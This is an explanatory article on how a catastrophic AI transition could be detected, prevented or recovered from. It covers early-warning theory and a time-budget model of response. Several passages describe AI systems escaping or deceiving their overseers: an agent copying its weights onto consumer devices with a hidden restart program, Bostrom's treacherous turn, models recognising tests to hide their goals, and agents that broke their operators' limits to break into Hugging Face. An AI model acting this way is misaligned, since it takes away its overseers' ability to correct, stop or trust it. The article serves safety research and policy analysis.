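# Detecting, preventing or recovering from a catastrophic transition in AI

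## What is a catastrophic AI transition, and at which points could it be interrupted?

A catastrophic transition in artificial intelligence (AI) is a sudden or gradual change, caused by AI, after which very large harm occurs or people can no longer correct the course. None has happened so far, but the worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all wrote about machines that might escape human control. In recent years, official documents have also covered the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, discusses it at length. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel made it the subject of its first thematic brief.

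Societies deal with many dangers only after the first damage. They rebuild after floods and rewrite the rules after plane crashes, which works as long as people and institutions can still repair the damage. After a catastrophic AI transition they might not be able to, so part of the literature asks what people could build beforehand, such as monitoring, emergency powers, plans and reserves. These can stop the failure only if the change gives signs, someone sees them, and the warning leads to effective action in time. If it is too late for that, they help only if people can still restore what they have lost.

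### Four kinds of transition

In 1965, the mathematician Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind (reproduced in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress in which AI does the research and years of advances happen in months or less. Based on estimates from historical data, if a company handed all of its AI research to AI systems and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues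 call the evidence for this preliminary and in places mixed.

An intelligence explosion need not be a catastrophe, and it could bring new medical cures forward by years. But it would be dangerous because it would leave less time to deal with everything else. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine. A state or company could also turn a modest lead into a decisive one before others had time to object.

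A loss of control to systems that resist correction starts with a "misaligned" system, one that pursues something its developers or users did not intend. Such a system may act to prevent people from changing it or switching it off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto consumers' devices before its operators isolate it. It also leaves a small program on those devices that scans the news and restarts the agent once reports indicate that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures.

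A cascade of failures can happen without any AI system having a hostile goal. Many AI systems that trade, allocate electricity or bid for computing power react to one another faster than people can follow, and an error in one becomes an input to the next. In Gruetzemacher's example, AI systems compete automatically for a resource and drain a power supply, or the ready money in a financial market, before anyone can step in. He compares cascades to stock market flash crashes, sudden price plunges in which automated trading plays a part. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) also uses very fast price swings as an example, but it cites research finding that most of the smallest crashes came from a single large order rather than a chain reaction.

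In the slowest kind of catastrophic transition, people hand over decisions to AI without any revolt or accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. A firm that lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers does better than competitors that keep a human manager in charge of every choice, so the competitors follow or go out of business. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' work has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each step can look sensible to those who take it, and people may even grow richer for a while. Eventually they can no longer steer the economy or the state, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues think could be "effectively irreversible".

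One kind of transition can cause or worsen another. An intelligence explosion could produce the systems that resist correction, and a society that has spent ten years handing its decisions to AI will find it harder to switch systems off during a cascade. The kinds differ most in pace, which ranges from minutes to decades.

### Loss of control and the point of no return

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) reviewed the definitions of "loss of control" in use and found them too diverse to yield a common one. The most widely used definition, from Bengio and colleagues, applies when at least one general-purpose AI system operates beyond anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) records. The newer wording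 also covers cases where a way to regain control is known but would be ruinous. Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A plan for containing the system and repairing the damage is worth having if control can still be regained, however difficult or damaging that would be, but if it can't, only prevention is useful.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower bar for loss of control: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The choice of definition affects how real incidents are classified. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks obtained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Stuart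 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counted this among "significant loss of control events", as the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026). It does not meet the definition of Bengio and colleagues, because people stopped the agents with far less difficulty than that definition requires. A more exact term is "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits.

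Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for a severe loss of control: a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. People can interrupt the process at any of these points by not building the capabilities, training against the propensity, or withholding the access. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems did not have the capabilities at the required level. In September, the UN panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in the Hugging Face incident. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

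Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe kind is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Part of the disagreement comes from treating control as all or nothing. *Signals in the Noise* treats it as a matter of degree and says it can be lost gradually through drift and dependency. A tool built to detect an agent escaping from a test will not show that a ministry's staff have forgotten how to do their own work.

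The point of no return is the moment after which no available action would restore human control or prevent the harm. It can come long before the harm itself. For example, *Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019) reports that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have begun an irreversible retreat. If that part collapses and destabilises the rest, the sea would rise by about three metres over centuries or millennia. People who waited to see that rise before acting would be several lifetimes too late to prevent it. The paper adds that people could still slow the damage after the tipping point.

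For AI, nobody knows where the point lies, and people might recognise it only after passing it. Its location also depends on what people have prepared, because it is defined by which actions are *available*. For example, staff who can shut down a power station by hand have an option they would lack if it were fully automated. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that engineers can shift some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by building controls that rely on physical and mathematical limits no AI system could get around, however capable.

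### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, yet hardly any could cause human extinction. They explain this by three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it then grows to a global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. A danger must get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is the product of the layers' probabilities of failure.

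One example is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to keep them from interfering with its objectives. The prevention layer fails because nobody foresaw the threat. The response layer fails because the system goes from harmless to overwhelming in a single jump in ability, which leaves few chances to act in between. Resilience normally depends on people being scattered over the planet, some with years of stored food, but this system would deliberately search for survivors.

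The scheme needs some adapting to fit the other kinds of transition, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote about extinction and expressly left aside other outcomes that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. If people gradually handed their decisions over to AI, everybody might be alive and well fed, and resilience as the paper defines it would have been achieved, but nobody could change the direction of events. For AI it makes sense to define the layers more broadly, as stopping a catastrophe from starting, stopping it from spreading, and surviving it once it has spread. Recovery is then a further task of restoring functions, institutions and human control after the damage.

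Monitoring supports the layers in this scheme but is not one of them, because it stops nothing itself. A telescope can serve prevention by giving people a few more years to try to deflect an asteroid. A hospital laboratory that identifies a new disease after the first ten patients serves response, because some damage has already occurred. Monitoring of AI likewise gives people time to act, but this helps only if someone is ready to use that time.

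For dangers that spread step by step, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend two things besides early detection. The first is to respond faster after detection by keeping the means of response always ready, with plans that people can carry out at once. The second is to make sure that the emergency cannot disable the plan. It would be a mistake, for example, to keep the instructions for a power cut on a computer. The equivalent mistake with AI would be a shutdown procedure that works only if the runaway agents carry it out.

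### The time budget

Whether a defence comes in time depends on a comparison:

detection + verification + decision + action < time to the point of no return

Each term is a length of time, and both sides start when the failure begins. Detection lasts until someone notices a sign, and verification until they are confident it is not a false alarm. Decision ends when a person with the authority orders a measure, and action when the measure takes effect. Specialists handle computer break-ins in a similar order, which Gruetzemacher applies to AI. Decision has its own term because the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power supplies, would need approval at the highest political level.

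Lenton and colleagues use a closely related comparison for the climate. They measure urgency as the reaction time after an alert, τ, divided by the time left to intervene, T. They then multiply urgency by the probability and size of the damage to measure how grave an emergency is. If τ/T is greater than 1, they write, "we have lost control". They estimated a reaction time of at least 30 years to reach net zero emissions, while the time left to intervene might already have shrunk towards zero.

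The table below works the comparison for AI with invented round numbers, in days. They describe no real institution and no real failure.

| Invented figures, in days | Ordinary institutions | Instant detection, all else unchanged | Automatic safeguards, decision made beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Decision | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Action | 30 | 30 | 1 |
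| Total | 180 | 120 | 3 |
| Failure that takes a year (365 days) | in time, 185 days to spare | in time, 245 days to spare | in time, 362 days to spare |
| Failure that takes a week (7 days) | 173 days too late | 113 days too late | in time, 4 days to spare |

Ordinary institutions can comfortably handle the failure that takes a year, but they are far too slow for the one that takes a week. Even perfect monitoring would not change this, because the other three steps alone take 120 days. Only the response in the last column fits into a week, because someone decided months earlier what would happen when a measurement crossed a given line. A safeguard that halts activity automatically like this is called a circuit breaker. One example is the rule that suspends trading when share prices fall too fast. The drawback is that a circuit breaker will sometimes trip for no good reason. Gruetzemacher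 considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, where a false alarm could itself be a disaster.

A slow failure can still be dangerous. If the year-long failure looks like ordinary progress and nobody recognises it for 300 days, the total for ordinary institutions rises to 420 days, and they miss the deadline by 55 days. The main worry about slowly surrendering decisions to AI is that people may never detect the failure, even if the steps after detection are feasible.

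A firebreak, a barrier built beforehand to limit how far a failure can spread, also gives officials more time to respond, even if they work no faster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that what counts as fast is relative, since technical and institutional progress may speed up the response as well as the threat.

This sum is a simplification. Some steps can overlap, as when engineers prepare a shutdown while analysts are still checking the alarm, and the right-hand side can only be guessed until it is too late to use a better estimate. The left-hand side also involves a trade-off, because people who verify less act sooner but are wrong more often. Policymakers face a wider version of this trade-off, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

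Researchers propose different responses. Chan and colleagues want governments to demand data on how far AI has taken over AI research, prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, would set limits now. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that AI development should probably slow down already, until the security and governance needed to slow it sharply later are in place. Gruetzemacher puts much of his hope in resilience, because hardened infrastructure and secure food supplies would help even if detection and verification worked badly. The most pessimistic view is that recovery is impossible in the worst cases, so any prevention has to happen before the point of no return.

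## Must an abrupt change announce itself beforehand?

The time budget begins with detection, which requires some sign of the change. Whether an abrupt change gives a sign in advance depends on its cause. Some systems weaken measurably for years before they fail. In other cases, a single shock or bad luck causes the change, or someone hides it until it is too late. Ecologists and climate scientists have a general theory of how systems weaken before they fail, and they have tested it on lakes, ice cores and beehives.

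### How a system slows down near a tipping point

A shallow lake can settle into either of two states. In the clear state, plants on the bottom hold the sediment in place, which keeps the water clear enough for more plants to grow. In the turbid state, loose sediment and algae keep the plants from coming back. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) describes what happens as more nutrients wash into a clear lake. The lake stays clear for a long time, then turns turbid when the nutrients reach a level at which the plants can no longer keep the water clear. Bringing the nutrients back to just below that level doesn't restore the lake, because the turbid state sustains itself. The nutrients have to fall to a second, lower threshold before the lake clears. Ecologists call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

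The level at which the lake turns is a tipping point, where a tiny change in conditions causes a large change in the system. The lake may change very little beforehand, so looking at the water is a poor way to tell how near the tipping point is. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) recommend looking at how fast a system recovers from small disturbances. They compare the system to a ball lying in a valley. If the sides are steep, a pushed ball soon rolls back to the bottom. As conditions worsen, the valley becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return, which is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point, the ball doesn't return at all.

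Storms and hot weeks push the lake all the time, so nobody has to do it on purpose. When recovery slows, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely, which statisticians call a rise in autocorrelation. The variance also rises, meaning the fluctuations get wider, because the effects of old shocks are still there when new ones arrive.

The simplest model shows by how much. Let *y*ₙ be the system's distance from its normal state at step *n*:

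*y*ₙ₊₁ = e^(−λ) *y*ₙ + σ*ε*ₙ

Here λ is the return rate per step, *ε*ₙ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The correlation between each value and the next is e^(−λ). Each step multiplies the variance *V* by e^(−2λ), and the new shock adds σ². Once *V* has settled, *V* = e^(−2λ)*V* + σ², so *V* = σ²/(1 − e^(−2λ)).

| Return rate λ | Autocorrelation | Share of a shock left after five steps | Variance |
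|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.7% | 1.16σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 8% | 1.58σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 5.5σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 95% | 50.5σ² |

The shocks are the same size in every row. If each step is a week, a lake with a return rate of 1 has recovered almost completely from a storm after five weeks, while a lake with a return rate of 0.1 still shows most of the storm's effect. An observer could notice this trend without knowing anything about plants or nutrients, which is why the method appeals to people who study systems they understand poorly.

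In the model, the variance grows without limit as λ approaches zero, but a real system with such wide swings will often shift to another state well before λ reaches zero. Scheffer and colleagues therefore treat the warning signs as evidence that the risk is growing, and say that the timing of the change remains hard to predict.

### The record in lakes, climates and beehives

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. According to *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. The food web was already reorganising by then, so the warning may not have come before the change began.

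Records of the distant past seem even more encouraging. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, examined eight abrupt shifts in the ancient climate and found rising autocorrelation before every one. One was the Earth's shift, about 34 million years ago, from a tropical state to a colder one with ice over Antarctica.

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, later reviewed 229 papers that had tried such methods on real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. The reviewers advise caution about the success rate because many of the studies used simple laboratory systems, and in most, researchers looked for signs only after they knew that a tipping point had occurred. Journals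 also prefer to publish positive results.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares the mistake of looking only at known collapses to the prosecution's reasoning in a California criminal case. The prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, so the man who did match must be guilty. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Even if any one innocent person is very unlikely to match, a person who does match could still be innocent, because several innocent people in a city of millions might fit the description.

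Boettiger and Hastings showed the same error in ecology by simulating an animal population whose living conditions never worsened. Some runs collapsed anyway, by chance. When they looked only at those runs, just before the collapse, they found rising variance and autocorrelation more often than in otherwise identical runs that survived. A population that dies out by bad luck has to suffer a quick string of losses, which looks much like slow recovery in the data. Finding warning signs before eight out of eight ancient climate shifts is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody counted how often the same signs appeared when no shift followed.

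In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured how often the signs fail. They fitted models to three data sets and simulated each system 500 times approaching a tipping point and 500 times in a stable condition. They set the alarm to go off falsely in 5% of the stable simulations. At that setting, rising variance detected 25% of the approaching tipping points for a simulated population, 5.0% for water fleas in a laboratory tank, and 5.4% for an ancient glaciation recorded in Antarctic ice. In the last two cases the alarm was worthless, because it went off about as often in stable simulations as in those approaching a tipping point.

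Boettiger and Hastings got better results by checking whether the data fitted an explicit model of a system nearing a tipping point, rather than looking for any rise in variance. This method caught 61%, 34% and 100% of the collapses respectively. The 100% was for the ice core, which had 121 data points, compared with 16 for the water fleas. All of these figures are a best case, because the simulated systems had the kind of tipping point that the methods assume.

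A warning sign can be real but of little use, as it is for honeybee colonies. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) confirmed that mathematical models of a bee colony slow down before they collapse. By simulating a record of 10,000 days (more than 27 years) and a more realistic record of one year, they found that detecting the signs takes longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. Temperatures in real hives showed trends that looked like slowing down, but these barely distinguished the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly.

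Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a useful warning sign must meet three requirements. The system must be able to produce the sign, the available measurements must be good enough to detect it, and it must be more common before a collapse than at other times. The hives met the first requirement and failed mostly on the other two.

Many abrupt changes don't meet even the first requirement. Boettiger and Hastings give the example of a sudden increase in fishing that pushes a healthy fish stock past its threshold. Earlier fish counts would give no warning, because the cause came from outside. Changes caused purely by chance give no reliable sign either, and a gradual trend is impossible to detect if conditions worsen too fast. Warning signs are even harder to find in systems with many interacting parts. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in some of these systems,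 the usual signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studies linked systems, where one system tipping can cause another to tip, and finds cases where the upstream system can give a warning but the downstream one can't. If an error in AI trading systems set off a power failure, grid operators watching only their own grid might therefore get no warning.

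### What AI development lacks

Critical slowing down happens in a system that a restoring force keeps near a normal state. AI development has no such state. Capabilities grow from one model to the next, and nobody expects a company's best model to drift back to last year's level after a disturbance. A statistician could subtract the upward trend and study the remaining scatter, but that scatter would mostly reflect when companies release models and which tests they choose.

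The theory also requires conditions to change slowly. A company can replace one model with a much more capable one overnight, which resembles the sudden increase in fishing more than the slow build-up of nutrients in a lake. Some systems tip because conditions change faster than they can adapt, though they would have coped with the same change if it had come slowly. Dakos and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping and think early warnings could sometimes precede it. Courts or schools that have to adapt to AI within months instead of decades might fail in this way.

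Comparable data are also scarce. Dakos and colleagues point out that autocorrelation can rise when a newer satellite sensor replaces an older one, even if nothing has happened on the ground. AI researchers have a similar problem, because they have to replace their tests whenever models get too good at them, and the model they measure this year is not the one they measured last year. To avoid biased samples, Boettiger and Hastings recommend running the same experiment many times, with and without the danger, but AI researchers can't do this because there is only one world in which to develop advanced AI.

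Some of the systems around AI fit the theory better. Engineers keep the frequency of a power grid close to a fixed value and record it constantly, so slower recovery from small disturbances might show up there before a cascade. Financial markets also produce plenty of data, but some crashes have followed a period of unusual calm. Scheffer and colleagues also point out that once traders discover a pattern that predicts prices, they make money from it until it disappears. Unlike a lake, which behaves the same whether or not a biologist measures it, traders react to what they learn, and capable AI systems may do so too.

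### Why the decisive failure might come without a usable sign

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives an early version of the argument. It starts from a psychology experiment in which smoke drifts into a room where students are filling out a questionnaire. A student who is alone reports the smoke about 75% of the time. A student sitting with two actors who ignore it reports it only about 10% of the time. The smoke is equally visible in both cases, but people don't want to look foolish by being the only one to react.

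A fire alarm solves this problem, even though, as Yudkowsky notes, it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave the building. He argues that there is no event everyone has agreed to treat as the alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some people had expected computers beating the world champions at chess and Go to signal AGI, but each time it happened, most observers decided that the task had not required general intelligence.

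Yudkowsky adds that even the people building a technology often can't tell how close it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Boettiger and Hastings would recognise a weakness in this part of the argument, because it draws on technologies that did arrive. A reader objected in an online discussion of the essay that AI itself had seemed ten years away for longer than he had been alive. We can't infer from cases like Wright's how often a technology that seems distant is about to arrive. But they do show that we aren't necessarily safe when a technology feels distant, even to experts, and Yudkowsky's conclusion requires little more than this.

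The fire-alarm argument is about people who have evidence but don't act on it together. A more troubling possibility is that the evidence itself is misleading. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one way this could happen, which he called the "treacherous turn". Suppose an AI system has a goal that its developers would not accept, and understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out. While it is weak, the best way to reach its goal is to behave well. Its behaviour may even improve as it becomes more intelligent, because it gets better at working out what the developers want to see. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. The developers would have seen test results improve for a long time before the disaster.

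A test is less informative if a dangerous model can recognise it and hide its goal. In an invented example, engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous goal. Harmless models pass their test 99% of the time, and dangerous models that don't try to hide pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would hide its goal during the test, it would pass as often as a harmless one, and the probability would stay at 10% even if the engineers repeated the same test a thousand times.

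Bostrom also described a version without any deception. An AI system has the goal of making its owner happy, and while it is weak it can do this only by being useful. When it becomes capable enough, it discovers that it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the owner's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, and a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong the day before, because the system had not yet thought of the plan.

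One condition for the deceptive version now seems to be partly met. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. This is not evidence that the models are hiding a dangerous goal, since a model could behave better in tests for other reasons. But whatever the reason, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

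Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument further on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying customers down to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said that the hull would fail, the company answered that its acoustic sensors and strain gauges would warn of the danger. OceanGate fired its director of marine operations after he warned in January 2018 that monitoring was not enough, because a hull can fail within milliseconds.

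In July 2022, passengers on the submersible Titan heard a loud bang on the way up, and the instruments recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company that operated it treated this as an emergency. Titan made several more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

A sensor that goes off at the moment of failure is useless if the failure takes milliseconds, because every step of the response takes far longer. OceanGate's sensors also gave a sign almost a year earlier, when there was plenty of time to stop diving, but the company had no theory for telling which readings meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI researchers are already in the same position of having signs they can't interpret. In laboratory experiments, researchers have induced AI systems to try to kill their operators, but they can't tell how much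 the systems were playing a role and how much they were pursuing a strategy.

Submarine builders eventually learned to read warning signs by studying the wrecks of earlier submarines. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not learn this way from an AI far more capable than humans, because the first serious failure could kill everyone, so they would have to read the signs correctly on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares add that studying a failed AI might not help much anyway, since experts still could not say what it had been thinking.

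The comparison is weaker in one respect, because experts outside OceanGate did foresee the danger and wrote to the company about it five years before the accident. They could foresee it because they knew a great deal about hulls from vessels that had failed or that engineers had tested to destruction. Foreseeing a catastrophe in AI therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn about larger systems from the failures of smaller, safer ones.

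### Could a hidden danger stay hidden?

People who expect useful warnings point out that hiding a goal is a skill that AI systems are unlikely to acquire all at once. A system has to understand its situation, work out what its developers are checking, and keep up the pretence over thousands of conversations. Systems that attempt this and do it badly should therefore appear before systems that do it well. Small children lie long before they lie convincingly, and their parents learn from it. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke their operators' limits and people found out, fit this expectation.

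Clumsy early attempts at deception may not provide a useful warning, for two reasons. First, developers usually respond to a visible failure by training the model until the failure stops. This might remove the bad goal or only the clumsy attempts, and the two results look the same from outside. Second, the clumsy stage could be short. If capabilities rise quickly, a company may have only one or two models that can attempt deception but are too weak to succeed, and its staff may dismiss the attempts as harmless oddities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect staff to dismiss them, and concede that these dismissals might even be right most of the time.

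Another reason for optimism is that a deceptive system has to avoid detection every time. Suppose each check has only a 5% chance of exposing it. Its chance of passing 100 independent checks is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A company with many users in effect runs far more than 100 checks, because any user who sees strange behaviour might share a screenshot of it.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the checks are independent. A system that has learned to recognise tests in general may pass all 100 for the same reason. If one deceptive system in ten could do this, the chance of escape would be at least 10%, no matter how many similar checks the company added. Once systems are dangerous enough, the defenders also need to succeed every time, because a single failure could be final. So the defenders have the advantage only if the checks differ enough and someone acts the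 first time a check exposes a system.

This suggests using several kinds of evidence that don't share a weakness. Researchers can test how a model behaves and examine the calculations inside it. The company's security staff can record which files and networks it uses, and an outside body can check how much electricity and computing power the company consumes. A model might learn to give reassuring answers, but this would not change the reading on an electricity meter. Each added measure makes deception harder but also brings its own false alarms, and a sufficiently capable system might gain access to the records.

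Experience with tipping points partly supports this approach. Boettiger and Hastings caught far more collapses when they looked for one specific pattern than when they looked for any rise in variance. A review by Dakos and colleagues found that indicators designed for a particular system, such as those medical researchers use for the onset of disease, did better than general ones, although few studies had tested most of them. AI researchers would therefore do better to identify what a particular dangerous plan would require, such as stolen computing power or copied weights, and look for that than to wait for a general sense that something is wrong.

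How much warning an abrupt change gives depends on the kind of failure. A plan that takes months and involves many steps in the outside world has to leave traces, however well the system behaves in tests. The failure in Bostrom's electrode example may leave none until the day it begins. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a very capable system would need few visible steps, while those who expect warnings think that even such a system would depend on machines, money and people for some time. Neither side can settle this by pointing to existing models, because none of them has the abilities in question.

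### Signs everywhere and no date

If people gradually hand over their decisions to AI, the difficulty is almost the reverse, because there would be plenty of signs and nobody would have to hide anything. Newspapers would report each new use of AI in government, and companies would boast about it.

The state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes is only one of the cases Kulveit and colleagues discuss. Employers also need workers, armies need soldiers, and films and songs need human authors and audiences, but only until AI can take over these roles. As people lose influence in one area, they also lose it faster in others. For example, companies that make most of their money with AI can use it to lobby for laws that favour further automation, and AI systems that write much of the news can influence what voters think of those laws.

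People could track all of this with statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. But it is hard to know which values are too high. In a hypothetical welfare office, staff personally check every claim at first, and the share they check falls by five percentage points a year. After fifteen years they check a quarter of the claims. No single year looked very different from the one before, and claimants may have received their money sooner each year. At some point during those years, the last employee who could judge a difficult claim without AI retired. The office may have lost the ability to go back at that point, though her colleagues saw only an ordinary retirement.

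Critical slowing down would not necessarily reveal when a system reaches a tipping point either. Dakos and colleagues note that the usual signs also appear before smooth, reversible changes, so we can't use them to distinguish a harmless transition from an irreversible one. The tipping point may also pass long before the damage is visible, as with the West Antarctic ice.

Slow change may leave decades for elections, strikes and new laws, but these can correct it only if they keep working. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would fail if AI could do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose the means to change course during the same period in which they came to see the need for it. If so, they would have less time to act than the number of years suggests.

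One idea from the theory of tipping points may still be useful here, which is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. Scheffer and colleagues say this would be the most direct way to learn how stable the system is. It is hard to do with the climate, but an office could switch off its AI systems for a day and record how fast its staff clear the backlog. If the backlog halved in one day this year and took a week to halve three years later, the return rate λ would have fallen from about 0.69 to 0.10 per day. The managers would learn that the office was losing its ability to recover, even if its everyday performance had kept improving.

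Such a drill would measure whether people can still do the work, but not whether they are free to take it back. A company could pass the drill every year and still leave its decisions to AI because it fears its competitors.

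## Could a runaway acceleration of AI research be seen as it begins?

An intelligence explosion should be easier to watch for than a hidden goal, because its defining feature is faster AI progress, which people can try to measure. AI companies already hold much of the data, but people outside the companies may not see it. And by the time the acceleration is obvious, there may be little time left to respond.

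### The feedback loop and what could slow it

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems, as they get better and faster at AI research, enlarge the workforce that does it, and this workforce then produces better systems. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

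An AI workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write). In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

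Four things work against the loop. The first is diminishing returns. Once researchers have made the easy discoveries, a field needs more researchers to keep up the same pace, as happened with computer chips, crops and drugs. The second is a shortage of computing power for experiments or of data for training. The third is that some tasks may be hard to automate. The fourth is that some steps take time, such as a training run, which can last three months or more.

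Chan and colleagues have little direct evidence on most of these. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. Models can get around this in mathematics and programming by attempting problems and learning from whether the attempts succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Long training runs matter less if a company can keep improving the same model after its main training, though it is unclear how much the model can improve this way.

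Researchers have studied diminishing returns more closely. λ describes how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work on a problem, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. Once AI does all of the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, keeps its pace if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values at which the acceleration would never happen. The estimates may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly in the same years and may account for some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers. They may also be too low, because most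 of them leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training.

### How much warning a doubling would give

Suppose a government treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as its alarm. The supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues contains a model from which we can work out how much time would be left. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *g* its growth rate, which is the "pace" in question. If AI does all of the research, and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, then

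*g* = *c* · *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. Since *A* itself grows at the rate *g*, differentiating gives

d*g*/d*t* = *k* · *g*², with *k* = λ − β

The time until the pace is *m* times its starting value *g*₀ is therefore

*t* = (1 − 1/*m*) / (*k* · *g*₀)

The first bracket is 0.5 for a doubling and 0.9 for a tenfold rise. For any positive *k*, the pace has therefore doubled after 5/9 of the time it takes to rise tenfold. If the tenfold rise takes a year and a half, the alarm goes off after about ten months, leaving about eight.

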